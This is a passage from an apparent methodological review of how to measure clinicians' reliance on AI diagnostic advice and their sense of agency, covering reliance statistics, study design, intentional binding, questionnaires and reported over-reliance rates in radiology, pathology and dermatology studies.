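The simplest statistic is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can overstate reliance because it includes answers that already matched before the doctor saw the advice. In the example, the share is 81%, but the doctor's first answers matched on 66 films, and the advice changed her answer on only 15. Two competent readers will often agree without communicating. If one is right 70% of the time, the other is right 80% of the time, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, they will agree on 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

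Two of the clinical experiments that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed show how far the two can diverge. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, and their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and theirs matched 72% of the time. Campagner and colleagues then calculated how much agreement with the AI had risen after the advice, correcting for agreement by chance. For the knee scans the rise was zero, and for the spines it was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in 3% of cases and the orthopaedists in 19%. (The second experiment had only 12 X-rays, so its figures are rough.)

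A better measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person switched to its answer. For the emergency doctor, it is 15 out of 34, or 44%. But it doesn't distinguish the 11 helpful switches from the four harmful ones.

Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out which accuracies are possible at each level of agreement on a binary task. If an AI is 80% accurate, a doctor who agrees with it on 81 films out of 100 can get anywhere from 61 to 99 right. She gets 99 right if all 19 disagreements are on films the AI got wrong, and 61 if they are all on films it got right. In the example, eight of the 19 disagreements were justified.

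The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two versions of a tool. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI with 70% accuracy whose users follow half of its advice at random and so score 50%. Two redesigns each raise the users' accuracy to 60%. With the first, users follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and the 10% they reject is all correct. A designer who compared accuracy alone would call the redesigns equal, although users of the second no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

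### Estimates on a scale

For a numerical answer, such as a probability or a dose, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in an appendix, which would make her score 4.)

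Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the measure can record partial reliance. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. If the AI says 22% and the doctor moves from 20% to 25%, her weight is 2.5. The formula also ignores direction. After advice of 60%, moving from 20% down to 10% scores 0.25, the same as moving up to 30%, so researchers should check which way each estimate moved. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was accurate. Reporting it separately for accurate and inaccurate advice gives a rough equivalent of the two relative measures.

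### Performance when the advice is wrong

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposed stress-testing decision support by giving users bad advice and measuring how much of their own performance they keep. For individual decisions, Liu calculates three quantities from the wrong-advice cases alone. B⁻ is the share that people got right at first, CP⁻ is the share they got right in the end, and Δ⁻ is the change from B⁻ to CP⁻. In the example, B⁻ is 12 out of 20 (60%) and CP⁻ is 8 out of 20 (40%), so Δ⁻ is −20 percentage points.

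Liu re-analysed five public datasets with 1,074 participants in total, and one of them shows why B⁻ is needed. In a trip-planning experiment, people's final accuracy under wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Accuracy was lower on complex tasks mostly because they were harder, rather than because they made people more vulnerable to bad advice. The accuracy of people's first answers had varied almost as much, and the advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average.

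People who resist bad advice can also make less use of good advice. In an experiment on judging art, the AI gave 244 participants misleading advice on five of 24 trials. Those who did better on these five trials tended to do worse on the other 19 (correlation −0.42). Liu therefore asks researchers to report performance under right advice as well as wrong advice. In the chest-film example, the doctor's accuracy rises from 73% to 86% on films with right advice and falls from 60% to 40% on films with wrong advice. This pair of figures is probably the plainest summary for a buyer.

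For single decisions, Liu's measures differ little arithmetically from those of Schemmer and colleagues. If nobody corrects an error that the AI also made, Δ⁻ is B⁻ multiplied by the share of right answers lost (60% × 33% = 20 points). Liu's more distinctive proposal is a measure for tools whose accuracy changes over time, as might happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. In a chess experiment, the quality of an AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. Participants had chosen good moves 70% of the time before the drop, but did so only 21% of the time over the next five trials and 33% over the last five. Liu divides each later score by the earlier one, which gives 0.30 and 0.47, and averages the results to conclude that people retained about 38% of their earlier performance. Their unaided first choices showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from the advice.

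This drop in quality is far more extreme than a hospital is likely to see, and ten trials leave little time to adapt. Liu also inspected the datasets while developing the measures, so the re-analyses illustrate the measures but do not test them independently. No one has yet used the framework in a trial designed for it.

### Simulated or real AI, and how often it errs

Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used no working AI. The experimenters wrote the advice themselves, which let them choose which cases it would get wrong. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed, 21 clinicians and trainees read electrocardiograms with the help of explanations they believed came from an AI. A cardiologist had written the explanations and had made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant.

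The drawback is that invented errors may fall on different cases from the real tool's errors. Software and doctors tend to get the same films wrong, which is why the doctor in the example was initially right on 73% of the films the AI got right but only 60% of those it got wrong. If experimenters scattered 20 errors at random, she would initially be right on about 14 of those films instead of 12. Many of the errors would also be on easy films, where a wrong label stands out. A study like this could make clinicians look better at catching mistakes than they would be with the real tool. It could also make them look worse, because they might learn to recognize a real tool's typical failings, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

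Experimenters also have to choose how often the advice is wrong. Making it wrong often gives more chances to observe over-reliance, but it distorts the overall result. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Their accuracy went from 55.5% to 53.9%, so the advice appears to have been useless or slightly harmful. But the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. If it had been right on 86% of them, its normal rate, and participants had behaved in the same way, they would have corrected errors on about 11% of reviews and lost right answers on about 2%. Their accuracy would then have risen to about 65%. (This assumes that they were equally good at judging the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong.)

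However, people may behave differently when the error rate changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly accurate AI and too little on less accurate AI. Clinicians who see an error in every second case may become warier than they would be on a ward, in which case the study would underestimate over-reliance. Researchers can use the tool's real error rate and observe few errors, or raise the rate and report results separately for right and wrong advice so that readers can recalculate them for their own setting. Testing two error rates would show whether this recalculation is valid.

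### Case order and second looks

Reliance can change during a session. Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify 50 people's occupations from short biographies, with advice from an AI that was wrong once in every block of five. The proportion who accepted the wrong answer rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Among those who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the time spent on each fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

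Either fatigue or growing trust in an AI that was usually right would explain this. To separate the two, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had some participants do the task in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. This made no clear difference, perhaps because participants also found ten sessions annoying. Researchers should put the cases in a different random order for each reader and spread the wrong-advice cases evenly, because tiredness would look like over-reliance if most of those cases came near the end.

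Asking every question twice creates another problem, because people sometimes change their answers just from looking again. In the knee MRI study, radiologists changed 6% of their answers after seeing the advice but moved to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, so the other changes can't have been deference to the AI. In an endoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues also re-analysed, participants watched a short video, answered, and then watched it again with the AI's marks on it. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the video twice. Researchers could measure this effect with a control group that answers twice without any advice.

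Alternatively, each clinician can read the films once with the AI and once without it, some weeks apart. This gap, or washout period, gives clinicians time to forget the films but does not remove the effect of practice, so half of them should start with the AI and half without it. In the experiment by Khoobi and colleagues, by contrast, everyone used the AI last. No fixed gap guarantees that clinicians will forget the films, and unusual films are easy to remember and likely to be ones the AI gets wrong.

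### How many readers and how many cases

Studies of AI-assisted decisions typically give each participant between 20 and 50 cases. Suppose the emergency doctor reads 40 films in such a study, and she and the AI perform as before. The AI will be wrong on eight films. She will start with the right answer on about five of those, and only these five can show whether wrong advice misleads her. At her true rate of one in three, she will typically give up one or two right answers, but there is a 13% chance that she will give up none and appear immune. If she gives up two out of five, the 95% confidence interval for her rate runs from 5% to 85%. If the AI were 95% accurate, it would be wrong on two films, and she would have about one chance to be misled.

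Under-reliance is easier to measure in the same study, because the clinician will make about nine errors that correct advice could fix. When a tool is usually right, researchers get more evidence about clinicians rejecting good advice than about them accepting bad advice, regardless of which does more harm.

Adding readers helps less than it seems to, because they all see the same eight wrong-advice films, and a film that misleads one reader is likely to mislead others. Ten readers like her would have about 48 chances to be misled. If these were independent, the interval around one in three would run from about 20% to 47%. If different readers' answers to the same film have a correlation of 0.3, the 48 chances are only as informative as 19 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 12% to 54%. Doubling the number of readers would raise the 19 to just 22, whereas doubling the number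 of wrong-advice films would raise it to 38.

A mixed-effects model is the standard way to allow for this. It treats each answer as the sum of several influences:

Log-odds that reader *i* gives up a right answer on film *j* = overall level + effect of the display or workflow + tendency of reader *i* + difficulty of film *j*

The model estimates how much readers vary and how much films vary, and widens the confidence interval for the effect of the display accordingly. Leaving out the variation between films makes results look too certain. Liu's dermatology dataset, for instance, has 223 participants but only five wrong-advice cases for each. Liu finds that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 7 points, with an interval from 5 to 9 that allows only for differences between participants. If everyone saw the same five images, that interval applies to how other participants would do on those images,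 and much less to other mistakes the AI might make.

Small denominators can also distort averages. Suppose one reader had one chance to be misled and kept her right answer, while another had nine chances and kept three. Their individual scores average 67%, but together they kept only four of ten right answers, or 40%. A reader with no chances has no score, and Liu leaves such readers out of the average. Authors should therefore state whether they averaged individual scores or pooled all readers' answers.

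Campagner and colleagues propose an odds ratio that uses every case, to avoid small denominators. For the doctor, this is the odds of being misled (4 to 96) divided by the odds of rightly rejecting advice (8 to 92), or 0.48. They argue that the larger sample can reduce uncertainty, but it does not seem to. Adding 900 films on which she and the AI were both right would change the ratio to 0.50, or four divided by eight, and it would still depend on the same 12 films on which she was misled or rightly rejected advice.

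Comparing relative AI reliance between groups of different skill is also risky, because the measure covers only cases that a person first got wrong. A specialist makes few first errors, and they tend to be on the hardest films, where even correct advice may look implausible. She could score lower than a trainee without being any more stubborn. Research in this area also includes few experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers.

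### When the advice comes first

In many hospitals, the AI has already marked the image when the doctor opens it. Schoeffer and colleagues give this as a reason to study AI-first designs, in which participants see the advice before answering. They add that people who answer first may anchor on their own answer. A human-first experiment could therefore underestimate how much the same clinicians would follow the advice in practice. Only four of the 22 reviewed experiments included an AI-first condition.

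In an AI-first design, readers give no answer before seeing the advice, so researchers cannot calculate either relative measure. If the emergency doctor had seen the advice from the start and still misread 12 of the 20 wrong-advice films, researchers could not tell which errors the AI caused and which she would have made anyway. To estimate the AI's effect, they need a separate group who read the same films without AI. If that group gets 60% of the 20 films right and the AI-first group gets 40%, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Researchers should assign readers to the groups at random, because a difference in skill could otherwise look like an effect of the AI. The comparison should also include films with right advice, or it will miss the AI's benefit.

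Even then, a control group shows only the net effect. If readers with the advice get four fewer films right, it may have misled them on four, or misled them on six and prompted a closer look that corrected two. Statistical models can go a little further. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models how people decide without AI, then estimates how assistance shifts those decisions, so it also depends on knowing what people would have decided unaided. If the budget allows, a third group can answer first and then see the advice, which would show whether committing to an answer changes how readers use the same advice on the same films.

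## Measuring the clinician's sense of agency

Comparing performance with and without AI shows how much the advice changes clinicians' answers, but not whether they still experience those answers as their own. To study that, researchers must first decide what to measure, because people use "agency" and "control" to mean at least four different things.

The feeling of agency is the unreflective background sense, during ordinary action, that one is the person acting. People tend to notice it when something goes wrong, as when they press a switch and the light stays off. The judgement of agency is a conclusion reached on reflection, such as "I made that diagnosis". The sense of agency, as defined earlier, covers both. Perceived autonomy is the feeling of having real choices and being free to take them. Actual causal control is the influence a person in fact has on the decision, regardless of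 what anyone feels about it.

| Concept | Question for the doctor reading a chest X-ray | Usual way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of agency | Does this act feel like mine while I do it? | Indirectly, through judgements of time |
| Judgement of agency | Did I make this decision? | Ratings and questionnaires |
| Perceived autonomy | Could I have decided otherwise? | Ratings and questionnaires |
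| Actual causal control | Would the report have changed if I had seen something different? | Experiments that vary the film and the advice |

*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses magicians' forcing tricks to separate three beliefs about a choice: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". In these tricks, a magician offers a spectator a choice of cards but steers her to a particular one, and she still feels that she chose freely. She may hold all three beliefs and be wrong about the last. Toida adds that outside influence cannot by itself rule out agency, since the order and layout of options affect almost every choice. A box that an AI draws on an X-ray guides the doctor's eye, but she may still examine the shadow inside it and make up her own mind.

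### Two hard cases

Suppose the emergency doctor reads a film, diagnoses pneumonia, and then finds that the AI agrees. A colleague glances at the AI's label and signs the report without reading the film, although he too would have diagnosed pneumonia if he had read it. Both reports would have been the same without the AI. But if the lung had been clear and the AI had still labelled it "pneumonia", she would have written "clear" and he would have written "pneumonia". Only she controlled the answer, although both might sincerely call the diagnosis their own.

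Agreement rates cannot separate these two doctors, because both reports match the AI's.

The other case is a doctor who signs off 50 AI reports in ten minutes. She spends 12 seconds on each, about half the time that readers in the experiment by Khoobi and colleagues spent on a film with a prefilled form. She presses every button herself and feels that she does. She is free to change any report, though a long queue may make that freedom seem theoretical. She may also judge that the decisions are hers because her name is on them.

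When a radiologist signs a batch of AI-drafted reports, how much she controls depends on what she would do with a wrong one. If the films are routine and an obvious mistake would stop her, she keeps some control over each report. If she would sign anything, her only decision is to trust the whole batch.

### Measuring agency by judgements of time

Intentional binding is the tendency to judge the delay between one's own action and its effect as shorter than it is. If someone presses a key and hears a tone half a second later, she typically judges the delay as less than half a second. If a machine moves her finger instead, she tends to judge the delay as longer. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported the effect in 2002, and many researchers have since treated a shorter judged delay as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

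Researchers measure binding in two main ways. Participants either watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted and when the effect occurred, or estimate the time between the two. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, recommend binding partly because it measures the degree of agency instead of giving a plain "me" or "not me". Binding also avoids some problems with asking people directly. According to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and the question itself may change the experience.

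Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested whether binding weakens as a machine takes over more of a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane on a set path. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading. There were four levels of automation:

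- The participant chose the heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, nine times at each level of automation. After each set of nine, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

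Each time automation increased, participants estimated a longer delay and gave lower ratings. At three of the four levels they pressed the same button and judged the same delay, so the difference probably came from what they had done before pressing it. This result is the most relevant to decision support, which also does part of the thinking and leaves the final click to the clinician. The comparison is imperfect because participants had to enter the computer's heading, whereas a doctor may reject the AI's diagnosis.

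Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates and ratings, and found an average correlation of −0.84. They took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, one per level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, so the result does not establish that both measure the same experience. Automation also made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs only within a range of delays that varies with the task, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

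### When time estimates and ratings diverge

Later work has made binding harder to interpret. Toida cites experiments in which binding occurred when a machine caused the effect, and others in which it was no stronger for voluntary movements than for passive ones. Kong adds that predictability and attention may contribute to binding, and that binding and ratings often don't correlate. According to the BIAL Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 21 binding studies with more than 1,000 participants found that binding depends on how people act and the kind of consequence that follows.

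An experiment with a simple game suggests that binding may not reflect who made a choice. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, analysed data from 47 people who instructed a computer to move a character left or right and collect points. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key, a computer voice repeated the direction, and the character moved. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

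Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they chose its direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer chose it. Their time estimates were about the same in both conditions. They judged the gap between their key press and the voice as relatively short, an effect called binding, but showed no binding between the voice and the movement. The difference between the two gaps is better supported than the absence of binding for the movement, because Didion and colleagues first adjusted the estimation errors for the length of the gap, which tends to centre them on zero. A designer could have told whether users had chosen the direction from their ratings, but not from their time estimates.

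The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (2026), Le, Burke and Bayliss asked people to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. Participants played alone or with "Bobby", a supposed artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program, set to act on 30% of trials and only when the circle was close to its maximum size. After each trial, participants estimated the time between a tone and a change of colour by holding down a key for that long, then rated their control from 1 to 100.

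| | Experiment 1, alone | Experiment 1, with Bobby | Experiment 2, alone | Experiment 2, with Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 123 | 123 | 102 | 102 |
| Rating of control | 69 | 63 | 72 | 62 |
| Judged gap ÷ actual gap | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Trials on which the participant acted | 82% | 68% | 83% | 66% |

With Bobby, people rated themselves as less in control and acted less often, but binding grew stronger. The evidence for the lower ratings is much firmer than the evidence for the stronger binding. People acted less often partly because they couldn't stop a circle that Bobby had already stopped. In the second experiment, having Bobby only watch made no clear difference to any of the three measures compared with playing alone.

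Le and colleagues propose that ratings reflect whom people hold responsible, while binding reflects how strongly people connect an action with its effect. That would explain why the two measures diverge, but it would make binding the wrong measure for a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors still feel they are making the diagnoses.

People's beliefs about an AI may also affect their sense of agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people feel less agency when they see an AI as more of an agent, even if their actual control is unchanged. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, however, people who generally attributed human qualities to machines did not report less control (correlation −0.04). The questionnaire measured only that general tendency, so what participants thought of Bobby may still have affected their sense of control.

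### From a button press to a diagnosis

The longest delay in the aircraft experiment was 2.25 seconds, but a diagnosis of pneumonia may not have its effect until the next day, when the antibiotics either bring the fever down or fail to. Limerick and colleagues caution that binding may not be a suitable measure for activities on much longer timescales. Researchers could measure binding when the doctor signs the report and the screen changes, but they would then be measuring agency over the signature rather than the diagnosis. A doctor might show binding for every signature even when signing 50 reports in ten minutes.

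Kong treats the decision as a separate level of agency and predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings at that level but leave measures based on outcomes unchanged. To test this, researchers would compare choices people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an AI has strongly suggested them. Kong presents no data and describes the method for studying decisions without visible action as still "to be developed".

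Some evidence suggests that people can feel agency without moving. Kong cites a 2021 experiment in which participants reported about as much agency when they believed a thought had triggered a sound as when they believed a movement had, but this evidence also came from ratings. Kong says the experience of deciding differs from confidence and from evaluation after the event, yet the main measure proposed for it is a report people give after they have decided. Toida calls the link between a choice and its author "authorship binding" but says the term introduces no new measure. Researchers who want to study this experience in diagnosis therefore still have to ask clinicians about it.

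### A questionnaire for diagnostic decisions

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), knew of no validated questionnaire on the sense of agency in clinical decisions, so the group, based mainly at the University of Milano-Bicocca, wrote one. It has 22 statements in three parts:

- Influence (nine items) concerns how far users felt that the system steered or constrained them. One item is "The system restricted my ability to decide as I wanted."
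- Ownership (seven items) concerns whether the decisions felt like their own. One item is "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own."
- Responsibility (six items) concerns whether they felt accountable, for example by being "prepared to justify and defend my decisions" to an outside reviewer.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) or mark it as not applicable. Some statements have the opposite meaning to the rest, to catch people who agree with everything. Statements from the three parts are mixed in random order.

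The questionnaire fits diagnosis far better than a time estimate does, but its three parts do not match the four concepts above. The item about restriction concerns perceived autonomy. So does "I felt free to make my own choice even when the system offered suggestions", which counts towards ownership. An item on who bears legal and financial liability may reveal more about the respondent's knowledge of the law than about the tool. (A later section deals with responsibility itself.)

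On some items, using advice well also counts as a loss of agency. Suppose the doctor first misses a pneumothorax, looks again because of the AI's mark, and recognises the thin line at the edge of the lung. She should agree that the system's information "influenced my decision-making process" and disagree with "Even without the system's recommendations, I would have reached essentially the same decisions." Both answers suggest less agency, although she checked the evidence and made up her own mind. The colleague who signed without reading could truthfully give the opposite answers. A buyer should therefore check the answers to individual items as well as the total scores.

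Fregosi and colleagues planned to use the questionnaire with medical students and clinicians at the University of Milan. Each participant would diagnose five written cases with a simulated system that recommends one diagnosis, fill in the questionnaire, diagnose five more cases with a system that presents competing diagnoses, and fill it in again. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order could raise or lower the second set of scores, and that repeated questions about influence, ownership and responsibility may change how participants think about these concepts. Assigning each participant to only one system, and giving the questionnaire once, would avoid both problems but require more participants.

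Data collection was still under way in 2025, and neither results nor a validation of the questionnaire appear to have been published since. Validation would mean checking whether answers to the items in each part correlate, whether the same person gives similar answers when nothing has changed, and, most importantly, whether scores change when researchers give clinicians more or less control. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competing diagnoses may preserve the sense of agency, but the findings it summarises concern accuracy and confidence.

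Other fields have the same difficulty. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glaw, 2026) reviews studies of robots and calls for standard definitions and instruments, and for longer studies in real settings. *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (2026) provides validated scales that separate loss of autonomy from loss of personal control, but they concern consumers' acceptance of autonomous technology, so their items would need testing with clinicians.

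### Searches, edits and overrides

Software can record what clinicians do on every case without interrupting them. One useful sign of agency is whether a clinician looks for her own evidence, for example by opening last year's film or enlarging a part of the image that the AI has not marked. Another is whether she adds findings that the AI did not mention. Participants in the annotation experiment by Levy and colleagues added less of their own when they had suggestions, and did not notice the change.

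Researchers can learn from edits to an AI draft only if they separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. Replacing "consolidation" with "no consolidation" reverses the finding, while rearranging a sentence may leave the AI's diagnosis unchanged. The number of overrides is just as ambiguous, since two overrides in 50 reports could be ideal if the AI was wrong on exactly those two. Douer and Meyer's measure has a related weakness. It counts choices that the system's output does not predict as the person's own contribution, so a doctor who overruled the AI at random would score well.

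Researchers can also classify the requests clinicians make to a language model. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* with 800 people recruited online to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. Some received a completed AI analysis, while others built one step by step by choosing what the AI should examine. The two groups prepared about equally thoroughly, but those who built the analysis made a wider range of analytic requests. Requests to verify or challenge the AI remained uncommon. In a clinic, asking "What else could explain this?" would suggest more initiative than asking the AI to shorten a report.

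Ma and colleagues also distinguished decision agency, the sense of controlling how the work proceeds, from psychological ownership, the sense that the result is one's own. A single question about agency would not separate the two. A doctor who tells a model what to include in a report may feel in control of the work without feeling that the report is their own.

None of these signs measures causal control directly. The most direct test is to combine each kind of film with each kind of advice and see which of the two determines the report. Suppose the emergency doctor and the doctor who signs everything both read films in such a test. These invented figures are the percentages of films that each reports as showing a pneumothorax:

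| Film | AI's advice | Emergency doctor | Doctor who signs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | 95% | 100% |
| Pneumothorax | Clear | 70% | 0% |
| Clear | Pneumothorax | 20% | 100% |
| Clear | Clear | 5% | 0% |

For the emergency doctor, changing the film but not the advice changes the percentage by 75 or 65 points, an average of 70. Changing the advice but not the film changes it by 25 or 15 points, an average of 20, so her reports depend mainly on what she sees. For the doctor who signs everything, changing the film has no effect, while changing the advice changes the percentage by 100 points.

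The test has limits. A doctor who makes her own decisions but reads films badly will get a low figure for the film, as will one who signs whatever the AI reports. The first doctor's low figure for the advice would distinguish them. The AI is also wrong on half the films, which may make readers warier than usual, and researchers can use deliberately wrong advice only on stored films, not for patients awaiting treatment. A milder version mixes a few wrong reports into an otherwise normal set of old cases and counts how many the clinician rejects.

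### Reading ratings beside behaviour

Suppose a doctor who signs 50 reports in ten minutes rates her ownership of the decisions near the maximum but stops only one of ten planted errors. Both measurements can be valid, because her rating is good evidence of her experience and her behaviour is good evidence of her control. But feeling that the decisions are hers will not protect her patients from the errors she misses. She already feels responsible, so showing her the nine errors she missed would be more useful than asking her to feel more responsible.

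If she stops nine of the ten instead, her speed and lack of edits are not worrying, because the remaining reports may have needed no changes. If the hospital set a minimum number of edits, it would only encourage her to reword correct sentences.

Another doctor may catch nine planted errors and search the films thoroughly, yet still complain that the system restricts her. Her answers about autonomy are worth examining more closely. The software may require a written reason for every override or hide alternatives she wants to consider, and fixing that could help her without changing its advice. She may also dislike working with AI.

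Ownership scores could fall after a hospital changes its software, even if doctors' searches, edits and responses to planted errors stay the same. The new software may have made the work feel less like their own, or the doctors may have answered differently because they had seen the questions before. A comparison group that keeps the old software and answers the questions twice can separate these explanations.

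A questionnaire at the end of a session averages over all the cases, so a doctor who felt in charge of 45 easy films and overruled on five difficult ones may still report high ownership. Researchers could instead ask one short question after a few randomly chosen cases and compare her experience of each decision with what she did. Asking after only a few cases would also limit how often the question itself prompts her to reflect.

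## How often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

The best-known measurement of over-reliance in medicine is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested grade was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones about 45%.

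Those gaps of 35 to 60 points probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions presumably raised scores on the other 28 films. The radiologists never read the films without suggestions, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later trial that compared right and wrong advice on the same cases. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and criticising their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know each physician's group gave this half an average score of 73.3%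 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. Physicians chose to look at much of this bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a model with this many errors is worse than no model.

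### Right answers overturned

The figure was much lower among pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI on the screen. Laboratories use such estimates to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and one common method needs at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

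In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved with the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, an expert moved with the AI from the wrong side to the right one. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, although the mean error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Some of the 38 reversals may have happened only because the experts reconsidered the case, since no control group repeated the task without advice.

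Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found far more over-reliance among 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, fluid behind the eardrum or acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that was wrong on three of them. Where the AI was wrong, participants had first given the right answer 322 times, and they switched to a wrong one in 174 of those cases (54%). Where the AI was right, they had first given a wrong answer 1,530 times, and they still gave a wrong one in 746 of those cases (49%).

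The 49% rate of under-reliance is less certain than the 54%. Hedman and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, but their counts imply a final accuracy of 70%. The discrepancy is entirely in the readings where the AI's advice was right. If all of it comes from corrected errors that were miscounted among the 746 uncorrected ones, the true rate of under-reliance was about 33%.

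Physicians resisted wrong advice more often in an experiment with a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 written questions and then saw answers from CORA, a model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. They also failed to adopt 61 of CORA's 171 right answers that would have corrected them.

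*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the lowest rate of following wrong advice, from a crossover trial in lung pathology. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with a real AI, which was wrong on 120 of them. They lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in 12 readings, and in 477 they were right with the AI after being wrong without it.

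| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of all decisions | As a share of decisions with wrong advice | As a share of right answers that wrong advice contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-cell percentage | Large errors on about half of the images | 6.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Eardrums | 14% | 3.2% | 22% | 54% |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 2.3% | 18% | 35% |
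| Lung tissue | 2.3% | 0.2% | 10% | Not reported |

### Why the rates differ

By the first measure in the table, pathologists estimating tumour percentages relied most on wrong advice, at 7%, and Swedish doctors gave up right answers less than half as often. But when wrong advice contradicted a right answer, the Swedish doctors gave up the right answer more than half the time. The pathologists' rate in that situation may be just as high, because the 7% is a share of all their estimates, including those where no right answer was at risk.

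Much of the remaining difference comes from how often each AI was wrong. If the eardrum AI had been wrong as rarely as the lung AI, and participants had behaved the same way, they would have given up right answers in about 0.5% of decisions instead of 3.2%. That is still higher than the lung pathologists' 0.2%. The pathologists were specialists doing their ordinary work, while the doctors and students judging eardrums had 30 seconds per photograph.

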